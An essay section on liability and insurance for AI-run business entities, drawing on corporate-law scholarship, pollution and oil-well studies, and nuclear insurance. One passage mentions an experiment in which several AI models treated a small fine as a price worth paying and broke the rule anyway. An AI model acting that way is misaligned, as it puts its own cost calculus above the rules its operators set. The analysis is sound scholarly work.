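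LoPucki (2026) proposes in *Against Limited Liability* that whoever controls an entity should be liable for the harm it wrongfully causes, whether or not they own shares. A deployer that sold its entities to a stranger but kept running them would still be liable. Liability would fall on whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act, so a deployer would also remain liable if it sold an entity after a mistake but before the resulting accident.

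LoPucki's proposal depends on actual control, so the owner of an entity with an AI manager could argue that the AI system made every decision. The proposal builds on earlier work by Nina Mendelson, whose own version covers anyone able to control a company. Mendelson's version would suit AI entities better, because an owner who can replace the AI system or switch it off has that ability even without using it.

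Pooling also fails if the ten entities really have ten different owners with little money. Hansmann and Kraakman call such people "high rollers". They cite a Texas oil trader who offered in 1990 to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so be liable for any spill, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American property and move to Switzerland, beyond the reach of American courts.

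Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that high rollers could take over many industries. A chemical plant, for example, needs a lot of equipment that lenders won't accept as security, so its owner must be fairly rich. The owner must also be able to manage the plant or choose someone who can. Neither requirement would do much to protect the public from AI entities, which can rent computing power and manage themselves. Hansmann and Kraakman add that industries with standard equipment, such as shipping, are easier to regulate directly. That may be true of AI entities too, because a safety rule for one widely used model would cover all the entities that run on it.

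### Making shareholders pay in proportion

Hansmann and Kraakman propose ending limited liability for accidents. When a company could not pay its victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to their shares. Their example is a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 percent and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. If a fire causes $200 million more in damages than the company can pay, the investor owes $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule for partnerships, the investor could owe the whole $200 million.

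This rule would make splitting pointless, and it would need no test of common control. An owner who holds all the shares in ten entities owes everything those entities cannot pay. If the owner has enough money to cover that, taking care saves the owner about $150,000 per agent however many entities there are. The weakness is the same as in the hotel example. If the investor's partners have nothing, the victims collect $10 million and lose the other $190 million, so a wealthy deployer might look for poor co-owners.

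Shareholders in a large, widely held developer could usually bear the liability. Hansmann and Kraakman think that even a catastrophe would rarely cost more than five times what a public company is worth. At that limit, a small investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000. Shareholders might sell when they heard about a disaster, so liability would fall on those who held shares when victims filed their claims, or earlier if the managers already knew that claims were very likely. It would also apply if the company dissolved without a successor. If the manager were an AI, a court would have to decide whether a warning in the system's logs counted as knowledge.

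The main objections concern enforcement. The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that existing rules on which state's law applies, and which courts have power over distant shareholders, would prevent a single American state from adopting the proposal, though she thought a federal law might work. Joseph Grundfest argued that investors beyond the reach of the courts could end up holding the risky shares. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to Alexander in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, restating the case for the proportionate rule.

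LoPucki objects that the proportionate rule could require thousands of lawsuits, whereas suing the controller would usually take one. This is a real difficulty for a developer with many shareholders, but it hardly matters for an entity with a single owner, like the AICs in Delaware's draft. To deal with foreign owners, LoPucki would require everyone who ultimately owns a business operating in the United States to accept the jurisdiction of American courts, and would ban anyone who did not pay a judgment from doing business there.

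### Developer liability backed by capital

None of the rules for deployers and their owners fully addresses the shared defect. Ten careful deployers with plenty of money would pay for the $1 million fix if they could evaluate it, but deployers with only $1 million each would not. Pooling their liability would still leave $90 million of the harm uncovered. Zucca would therefore make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover it.

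Liability would not be enough without the capital to back it, because a developer could sell its model through a subsidiary that has $5 million and would gain only $75,000 from the fix. The rule on common control would therefore have to cover developers as well as deployers.

The capital is expensive if a developer has to set it aside. At a cost of two percentage points, a $66.7 million reserve costs about $1.3 million a year. If the figures in the shared-defect example are annual, the fix gains only $500,000 net, so a reserve created just for this purpose would cost more than it gained. A large developer avoids this expense because it already has offices, cash and computing equipment that victims could claim. For a smaller developer, making shareholders liable would be cheaper than holding a reserve. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that investors can often bear the risk of unusually large damages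 more cheaply than the company can, because they can spread their money over many companies.

Lawfare compares a possible attack on infrastructure using AI with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and argues that probably no AI firm could cover such a loss alone. Google's parent company might manage it, but most developers could not, so like Shavell's reactor owner, they would gain little from precautions that matter only in such a disaster. Developers of free models pose a further problem because they charge deployers nothing and so cannot build the cost of liability into their prices, and many of them are in countries where a judgment would be hard to enforce.

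Victims would also have to prove that the defect was in the model. In the shared-defect example, ten similar accidents in ten unrelated businesses would be strong evidence against the developer. If models from different companies share an error, as Bauer expects, victims may find it much harder to show whose defect it was.

American regulation of hazardous waste offers some evidence that capital requirements and wider liability can work together. In the 1970s, according to Hansmann and Kraakman, the industry was made up mostly of small firms with very little capital. A 1976 law required waste companies to hold minimum assets or insurance. A 1980 law made the owners and operators of waste sites liable for the contamination, and courts sometimes extended this liability to parent companies, lenders and customers. The industry then came to have fewer, larger firms with substantial capital.

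Hansmann and Kraakman add that waste companies kept forming subsidiaries, because parent companies could apparently still escape liability in some cases. They reject the view of another scholar, Dent, that the 1980 law had made firms smaller. This history covers the size and wealth of firms, not how much waste they spilled. It is still a useful precedent for AI entities because it suggests that an industry organized to avoid liability can change when the law makes the firms behind it pay.

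## Whether limited liability makes company owners less careful

No country has a record of accidents by AI entities, so the evidence comes from ordinary companies. The most direct test involves Superfund, the 1980 American law that makes the owners and operators of waste sites liable for contamination. Clean-ups at sites on the government's priority list cost $43 million on average. If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, a parent's chance of having to pay depended on where in the United States the subsidiary's plant was.

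### The *Bestfoods* decision

Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some held a parent liable if it actually controlled the subsidiary, some if it merely had the power to, and others only if they would have pierced the corporate veil anyway. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. A parent now counts as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and monitoring its performance are not enough.

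The rejected tests resemble the control-based rules that LoPucki and Mendelson propose, so *Bestfoods* gives some idea of what happens when a legal system abandons such a rule.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, treat the decision as a natural experiment because it strengthened liability protection for the parents of about half the plants in their data and changed little for the rest. They compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using the reports on toxic chemicals that plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data cover 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main estimates compare plants with the same parent and allow for trends in each chemical, so a parent's general financial trouble would not explain the result.

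They estimate that ground pollution rose 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to other plants. They found no increase at plants without a parent company, which the decision could not affect. Air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups rarely dealt with at the time, did not change measurably either.

The cause seems to have been less care rather than more activity, since production and employment stayed about the same. Plants report whether they have reduced waste by improving their production process, for example by modifying equipment. These improvements became 15 to 17 percent less common, falling from about 5 percent of the yearly reports on each chemical to just over 4 percent. Simpler measures, such as better record keeping, stayed about as common as before. The data do not include how much the plants spent.

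In the judgment-proof model, a stronger shield matters only if the subsidiary might be unable to pay. Consistent with this, Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution and the missing improvements both came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, although they urge caution because these subsidiaries differed in other ways too. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent, possibly because parents were leaving less money in their subsidiaries.

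### Doubts about the pollution figures

Most plants release none of a given chemical into the ground, while a few release enormous amounts. To handle such lopsided data, Akey and Appel analyzed the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common method can get even the direction of an effect wrong. The 5 to 9 percent figure also expresses the estimated change as a percentage of the average logarithm, so it is not a percentage of pounds.

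Cohn and colleagues reran the simplest version of the analysis on the same data. The original method reproduced the original coefficient of 0.047. Poisson regression, which models the pounds directly, gave −0.050 with a standard error of 0.138, or a 5 percent fall in pollution with a margin of error from a 27 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out the increase that Akey and Appel reported, but it does mean that the evidence for an increase depends on the statistical method.

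Poisson regression may not be the right method either. In *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, Capponi and Qu (2025) found that it can perform poorly when data contain many zeros and have uneven variance. They tested it on company defaults, credit ratings, patents and real estate investments, not on the *Bestfoods* data, so the size of the pollution effect remains uncertain.

Two of Akey and Appel's results avoid the problem because they concern yes-or-no outcomes. One is the decline in process improvements, which measure care better than pollution does because pollution also depends on luck and output. The other is that plants with publicly traded parents became about 3 percentage points more likely to release a given chemical into the ground at all. Both results still come from a comparison of only eleven judicial regions.

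A later ruling, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, moved the law the other way by making it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy. Lenders to a struggling company then stood to lose money if it polluted, so they had a reason to press it to stop. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that loans became more expensive for companies near bankruptcy that released the relevant chemicals, and that their pollution fell. Pollution moved in the expected direction after both rulings, which is unlikely to have happened for unrelated reasons.

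### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

Texas required drillers to secure funding for clean-up without changing its liability rules. An oil or gas well that isn't sealed at the end of its life may contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Many Texas drillers were tiny, and the smallest fifth earned less than $27,000 a year from their wells. A driller of that size could go bankrupt and leave its wells for the state to seal. A 2001 law required drillers to obtain a bond or similar guarantee for clean-up costs beyond their own assets, starting with licenses up for renewal in March 2002.

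Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule raised the share of drillers leaving the industry by about 5 percentage points, to 16 percent. State officials assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when the rule would apply to them. The table, from Boomhower's appendix, shows the percentage of drillers in each size group that left each year, with years running from March to February.

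| Size of driller | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Departing drillers abandoned about 16 unsealed wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23 percent per lease (an area where a driller has the right to produce). According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules, while large drillers' record hardly changed.

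The improvement came partly from better practices and partly because the drillers with the worst records left. Small drillers that had to hold a bond also cut their output by about 5 percent. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production, and Boomhower suggests that the harm to society from some of the rest may have outweighed its value. The rule therefore affected how much drillers produced as well as how careful they were.

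These environmental results compare the years before and after the rule, so another change in Texas could have contributed. That is less likely because the large drillers' record stayed steady, and most other changes would have affected them too. The study is also better evidence about judgment-proof owners in general than about limited liability, because a driller who never formed a company can go bankrupt too.

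A bond helps only if it is large enough. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the money set aside in 15 states, which account for nearly all American oil and gas production, covers less than 2 percent of the projected clean-up cost. If legislators set minimum capital for AI entities similarly low, the requirement would have almost no effect on care.

### Moving the hazard to a smaller company

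Owners can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work elsewhere instead of making it safer. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company can hand the hazardous stage of production to a small, separate firm, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to more small corporations entering risky sectors.

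The number of new firms does not show why they entered or whether they were less careful than the firms they replaced. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* examines pollution directly, using differences in when and where American states introduced strict liability for it. After allowing for the possibility that pollution influences which rule a state adopts, the paper finds that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow in response. This weakens the claim that liability increases the number of small firms in an industry, but not the claim that small firms end up doing the dangerous work.

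The Texas rule led small firms to leave, the opposite of the effect that Ringleb and Wiggins describe. The two findings are compatible because stricter liability alone gives a company an incentive to move risky work to a firm that cannot pay damages, and a bond removes most of that incentive.

The newest evidence comes from tracking individual oil and gas wells as they change hands. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be sold, and to go to firms with lower revenue. According to NBER's summary of their research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), the data cover hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023, and about 8 percent of wells get a new operator in a typical year. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands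 were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later. Wells that small firms owned or bought were the least likely to be sealed.

Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so a wealthy seller gains by passing the duty to seal it to a buyer who may go bankrupt. But small firms may also buy old wells because the firms have lower running costs and can keep a poor well profitable for longer. Wells that went to small firms were more likely to stay in production, which fits this explanation. The explanation is less convincing for the idle wells, although some of their owners may have been waiting for higher prices.

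### Ten taxi companies with two cabs each

Splitting a business into separate companies need not change how it runs. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals considered the ten taxi companies that Hansmann and Kraakman use as an example. According to the injured pedestrian's complaint, the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. Each cab carried only the legally required $10,000 of liability insurance. The dissenting judge added that the companies owned only the cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and that the owners continually drained the income.

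Other fleets were much larger. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a lower court in New York inferred that the owners of 150 companies with two taxis each had set up the companies to limit how much they could lose from any one accident.

The majority in *Walkovszky* described two situations in which a court could disregard such an arrangement. If the ten companies were really a single business, a victim could collect from all of them. If Carlton was doing business as an individual, for instance by moving personal money in and out of the companies at will, the victim could collect from Carlton. The complaint described the first situation but not the second, so the court dismissed the claim against Carlton and let the pedestrian file an amended complaint.

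The majority refused to hold Carlton liable solely because the companies had little capital. It pointed out that thousands of drivers owned their own cabs through companies with the same minimum insurance, and thought that any increase in the minimum should come from the legislature. The dissenting judge would have held the shareholders liable because they had deliberately underfunded the companies. He relied partly on a California case in which a girl drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets, and the court held one of the company's organizers personally liable.

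The first route is close to Zucca's proposal to pool liability across entities under common control. Pooling would have helped the pedestrian little if the other nine companies owned only mortgaged cabs, and it would fail in the same way for ten AI entities that rented their computing power and paid out their profits. It must be combined with a rule that keeps money in the entities, or with a claim against the owner.

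The case is evidence about how owners arrange their businesses, but not about how safely the cabs were driven. A human driver can get hurt in a crash, and victims can sue the driver personally, as this pedestrian did. Human drivers have both of these reasons to be careful under any company structure, but an AI system driving the same cab would have neither.

### Why many shielded companies are careful

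Nearly all large companies have limited liability, and many are very careful. The largest Texas drillers rarely abandoned wells even before the bond rule, presumably because they had assets to lose and planned to stay in business. In the *Bestfoods* data, most process improvements continued after parent companies gained liability protection. The subsidiaries' own assets were still at stake, and other pressures probably mattered too.

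One of these was a separate federal law that governs how operating plants dispose of toxic waste and lets officials order clean-ups whether or not a parent company is liable. Akey and Appel consider this regulation an imperfect substitute, because regulators know less than companies do and the law mainly deals with firms that are still solvent.

Managers can personally face criminal charges whatever the company's structure, though criminal law matters more for deliberate wrongdoing than for accidents. Customers can also demand that a company be careful, mainly to protect themselves.

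The estimated increase in pollution after *Bestfoods* was nearly three times as large at plants with publicly traded parents as in the full sample, even though concern for their reputations might have been expected to restrain these companies most. Akey and Appel suggest that executives' pay was part of the reason, since the increase came from companies whose executives gained most from a volatile share price. They also cite *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a study of the chemical company DuPont, for the argument that companies can be well aware of their liability for pollution without being deterred by it.

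Companies in financial trouble also do not always gamble with other people's money. Akey and Appel acknowledge several studies that found evidence against such gambling, including research by Gormley and Matsa, whose *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010) examines how companies respond to the risk of large liabilities. Gormley and Matsa conclude that corporate governance is particularly important in such companies. An AI entity with a single owner and an AI manager would have no outside shareholders or independent directors to object to a dangerous plan.

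### What carries over to AI entities

The *Bestfoods* result is most relevant to an AI entity whose human owner decides how much to spend on precautions. Delaware's draft law would block some of the same arguments for making an owner pay, but only if the AIC has adequate capital. That condition matters because the harm after *Bestfoods* came from financially weak subsidiaries. If Delaware set the minimum capital low, the law would protect the owners of similarly weak companies.

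The effect would not be the same size for AI entities, because they are much cheaper to create than chemical plants. A driller who disliked the Texas bond rule could not move the wells to another state, but the owner of an AI entity could register it elsewhere and keep serving the same customers. A capital rule would therefore have to apply wherever an entity does business, not only where it is registered.

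A shield might also increase activity more than it did in the pollution study. Akey and Appel think production stayed the same because much of the cost of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution does not depend on how much a plant produces. The expected damages from AI entities rise with each copy an owner puts to work, so a shield would make every extra copy cheaper to run.

These studies have no close equivalent to the developer, because a chemical company can usually change its own production process, while a deployer depends on another firm's model. A developer's wealth encourages care only to the extent that victims can recover damages from it. Many large developers have a lot to lose, like the biggest Texas drillers, but so did the publicly traded parents in the *Bestfoods* study, and their plants polluted more once the law left more of the clean-up costs with their subsidiaries.

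## Whether insurers would restore the incentive

An AI entity with $1 million has no reason to insure against causing $10 million of harm. If it is uninsured and careless, its expected loss is $20,000. A policy for the whole loss would cost at least $50,000, most of which would go to victims it could otherwise leave unpaid. Proposals for AI entities therefore usually make insurance compulsory, as the European Parliament's resolution suggested for robots. Victims would then get paid, but whether anyone took more care would depend on how well the insurer could observe the precautions taken.

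### Premiums with and without care

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares insurers that can observe a customer's precautions with insurers that cannot. Suppose the law makes the entity buy $10 million of cover, and competition keeps the premium equal to the claims the insurer expects to pay. An insurer that can verify whether the entity takes the $100,000 precaution charges $50,000 if it does and $200,000 if it doesn't. The precaution lowers the premium by $150,000, the same amount by which it lowers expected harm to society. The entity takes the precaution because this reduction exceeds its cost.

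An insurer that can't tell whether the entity takes care has to charge the same premium either way. Because the policy also pays for any accident, the entity gains nothing from care and takes none. The insurer expects this and charges $200,000. The table also shows a strictly liable deployer with $20 million, which takes care when uninsured but stops once a policy pays for everything.

| Who is liable, and insurance | Premium without care | Premium with care | Total cost without care | Total cost with care | Takes care? |
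|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity with $1 million, uninsured | None | None | $20,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Entity, insurer observes care | $200,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Entity, insurer can't observe care | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Deployer with $20 million, uninsured | None | None | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Deployer, insurer can't observe care | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | No |

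Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a firm count its own assets toward the required sum. The deployer could then go without a policy and stay careful. The entity would buy about $9 million of cover and have about $800,000 of its own left to lose after paying the premium. If the insurer couldn't observe care, the precaution would save the entity about $12,000, compared with $15,000 without insurance.

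When insurers can't see whether a customer is being careless, they usually leave part of each loss with the customer. That doesn't work for a poor entity, because it would have to bear about $6.7 million of the loss before the precaution was worthwhile, and it has only $1 million.

Compulsory insurance can still improve the decision about whether to run the system at all. An uninsured entity would go ahead with the deployment worth $120,000, but it would not if it had to pay a $200,000 premium. The same premium would also deter it from a deployment worth $180,000, even though running that one with proper care would be justified.

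Insurance is also cheaper than a reserve. The deployment worth $300,000 became unprofitable with a $10 million reserve, because the idle money alone cost $200,000 a year. With an insurer that can observe care, care and the premium together cost $150,000, plus the insurer's own expenses. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best minimum asset requirement.

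If insurers can't observe how much care a person takes, requiring insurance may be better or worse than not requiring it. In one example, a person with assets of 50 might cause harm of 100, and spending 2.49 on care cuts the probability of harm from 15 to 10 percent. Without insurance, care reduces his expected loss by 2.50, slightly more than it costs, so he takes it. If the law makes him buy a policy for about 3.66, he has only about 46 left to lose. Care then reduces his expected loss by only 2.32, less than it costs, so he stops taking it.

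These results concern precautions that make an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study injurers who control the size of the harm, and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be the best policy. An insurer that observes precautions would also give injurers a reason to limit the harm. The safeguard that caps the harm at $2 million was worth nothing to an entity with $1 million, but it would cut the entity's premium from $200,000 to $40,000.

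### When insurers make their customers safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites evidence from car insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that insurance makes drivers less careful, but Jin and Vasserman (2021) found that drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

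Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if firms are already less careful than they should be and the insurer corrects more carelessness than its policy encourages. Insurers work hardest on large policies because dealing with each customer costs money. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialized insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. Fierce competition can discourage safety work because a rival can offer a lower premium to a customer whose safety improvements the first insurer paid for.

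Clear and strict liability also helps. An insurer can reduce claims either by preventing harm or by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Strict liability makes this less useful, because the customer owes damages even if no one can prove it was careless.

The developers of the most advanced models have several reasons to invest too little in safety, which an insurer might help correct. They are racing for market share, each gains only part of the benefit of its own safety research, and one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all. Trout also thinks that young companies with optimistic founders underestimate rare catastrophes. But insurers may find the risks hard to assess, because the technology changes quickly, there is almost no record of losses, and most of the expertise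 is inside the companies they would be insuring.

Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer they own together. Trout advises against making many developers and deployers carry around $100 million each for all kinds of harm, because insurers would sell standard policies and learn about the risk only as claims came in.

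Compulsory insurance for AI entities would probably resemble the second scheme, with even smaller policies. The premium on a $10 million policy is unlikely to cover a team of engineers to inspect one entity. But hundreds of entities may run on the same model, so an insurer could test the model once and use the result in every policy. The test would help the insurer price the developer's safety work, but it would not show whether a particular deployer read its alerts.

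### Whether large developers are judgment-proof

Trout tests developers' finances against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could very probably pay. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably become insolvent. Anthropic might survive by raising more money, OpenAI's position was unclear, and xAI seemed better placed because of its computing equipment and Elon Musk's wealth.

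Trout earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and calls the new result a surprise. The result depends on the $20 billion ceiling. A $125 billion disaster, on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, would bankrupt more of these companies. The figures also date from 2025, and Trout expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

Trout adds that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would probably not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout acknowledges that this is an intuition, but it points to a limit of the economic model. A developer that expects to dominate an enormous market may care more about being first than about its expected damages. A premium due this year might affect its decisions more than a lawsuit that may never come, but only if safer practices noticeably lowered the premium.

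### The market in 2026

American insurers have been removing cover for AI-related harm from ordinary policies. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that three standard exclusions became available in January 2026 for commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Of the other two, one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other removes it only for harm from products and completed work.

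By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had each filed to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by midyear, though this is not a count of policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), said in July that insurers had not yet settled which exclusions they would use or how broad these would be.

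In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading to errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Erin Kenneally said on the podcast behind *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if they think they lack it. Other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this could lead to disputed claims.

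Excluding AI-caused harm from a policy may make a rich deployer more careful, because the deployer has to pay for that harm itself. But for an entity with $1 million, the exclusion would defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance, because the entity could show a regulator a $10 million policy that paid nothing when its AI system injured someone. A law that requires insurance would therefore also have to forbid insurers from excluding the harm the AI system is most likely to cause.

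Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Trout lists startups including Armilla AI, Testudo and AiShelter, along with products from Chubb and Munich Re. In late 2025, these covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers, so they did little for bystanders or for the victims of a catastrophe. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) reported that no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaced the cover that contractors were losing.

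Premiums for AI risks seem likely to vary more with what a business does than with how carefully it does it. Trout accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction that insurers will rely on facts they can easily check, such as the size of a company's operations and the sector that uses its products. This pricing would discourage dangerous deployments, but the entity in the third row of the table would still pay $200,000 whether or not it took care.

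Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Cyber insurers already require customers to use multi-factor authentication, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI system reads. If insurance is compulsory, an entity that refuses the condition cannot operate, so the condition works even without a discount, provided other insurers don't sell the same cover cheaply without it. If an insurer charged careless entities $120,000 to win customers, they would pay less than the $150,000 that care and a fair premium cost together. Trout would accept only insurers with strong financial ratings, partly to prevent such underpricing.

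### Why a shared defect is hard to insure

Insurers prefer to cover many independent accidents because they can predict the total. In the earlier example of 100 careful deployments, a shared defect left expected claims at $5 million a year but put the whole $1 billion loss into one year out of 200.

Fair premiums would take 200 years to add up to $1 billion. Holding that amount in reserve would add $20 million to the insurer's annual costs, raising the premium for each deployment from $50,000 to $250,000. A large insurer could charge less because the same reserve can also cover unrelated risks, such as storms, but it would probably still cap its payout for any one defect.

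A limit on the insurer's total payout would remove much of the safety benefit. In the earlier example, ten thinly funded entities would not pay enough for the developer's $1 million fix. If they were fully insured and the insurer recognized the fix, their premiums would fall by $1.5 million in total, so they would pay for it. If the insurer limited its payout to $10 million for the whole group, their premiums would fall by only $150,000, which is less than the fix costs.

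Cyber insurance suggests that shared failures can be at least partly insured. According to Trout, the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims that year were only about a third of their premiums. They had protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Insurers had made no such preparations for the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

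Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have anticipated but fail at pricing others. They know that AI models share flaws, but they don't know which flaw will matter or how many businesses it will affect.

### What nuclear liability law does

American law already has a scheme for rare, enormous accidents. Insurers at first offered nuclear plants no affordable cover, and utilities would not build without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channels liability to the plant's operator, whose insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident. Operators must carry insurance, which they buy from a pool now called American Nuclear Insurers. The law caps the total that victims can claim for one accident, and the government backs losses that private insurers do not cover. Since 1975, the law has also required every operator to contribute if any plant has a major accident.

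The pool comes closer to the observant insurer than anything in the AI market. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for poor results, and its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's. It also seems to have judged the danger well. According to a 1981 study, its premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

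Even so, the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 at an insured plant. Operators created a mutual insurer and a strong peer-inspection body only after the accident, although the 1975 rule had already made them pay for one another's accidents. Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals regulate better than other insurers, but the accident itself and the fear of tougher federal rules may explain as much of the improvement.

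A cap weakens incentives in the same way as a lack of assets. In the earlier model of gradual safety work, halving the developer's share of the loss cut its safety spending by about two thirds. Trout thinks a high enough cap does little harm, because firms would not do much more safety work if they faced even larger damages. That may be true of testing, but it leaves out precautions like Shavell's concrete shell around a reactor, which matter only in the worst accidents. A free public backstop weakens incentives in the same way as a cap. Elsewhere, Trout has proposed that the government charge a risk-based premium for covering losses too large for private insurers.

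Channelling also removes everyone else's liability, and with it much of their reason to take care. Trout would channel liability to developers only for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm outsiders. Channelling to developers makes sense for a shared defect because deployers usually cannot repair it.

The pool can inspect each plant because there are few of them and they stay in one place. There are also few developers of advanced models, so the nuclear scheme would suit them better than it would suit thousands of AI entities that an owner can create or close in a day.

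### Who would buy the policy

If the AI entity buys its own policy, its owner bears the cost through lower profits. If the deployer is the owner, an insurer that observes its precautions gives it the full $150,000 incentive to take care. The developer benefits only indirectly. As with risk-based charges for a fund, careful entities would pay more for a model that lowered their premiums, but only if the insurer knew which model was safer.

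An AI manager might also respond better to an insurer than to the threat of a lawsuit, because an insurer can require a precaution as a condition of cover, which is closer to a command than to a fine. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, most models obeyed a plain command, while several treated a small fine as a price worth paying.

The developer could instead buy one policy for all 100 deployments. Its premium would be $5 million if every deployer took care and $20 million if none did. If all were careful, the $1 million research program that halved the remaining harm would save the developer $2.5 million directly. A single large policy would also get more of the insurer's attention. Deployers would no longer pay for their own carelessness, but each careless one would add $150,000 to the developer's premium. The developer would therefore have good reason to make monitoring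 a condition of using the model, though it would still have to find out whether deployers complied.

A large developer might buy the policy from a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The premiums would then stay within the group, and no outsider would have a financial reason to check the developer's precautions. Trout would not let captives satisfy the requirement.

Users are the least suitable buyers, because an insurer would find their care as hard to measure as a fund would. A user insured against her own losses would also have less reason to check the AI's output. Trout cites research by Hanson and Logue showing that insurers covering small, frequent product accidents seldom make much effort to improve consumers' behavior.

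Requiring the deployer to buy the policy, while letting its insurer recover money from the developer after a defect, would give both firms a reason to take care. This arrangement resembles Wagner's proposal for robots assembled from several makers' parts. But the developer could undermine it with contracts in which deployers promise not to sue. An insurer generally takes over only the rights its customer had, so it usually could not sue either. Unless the law overrode such promises, the developer would gain from a safer model only if insurers could tell models apart.
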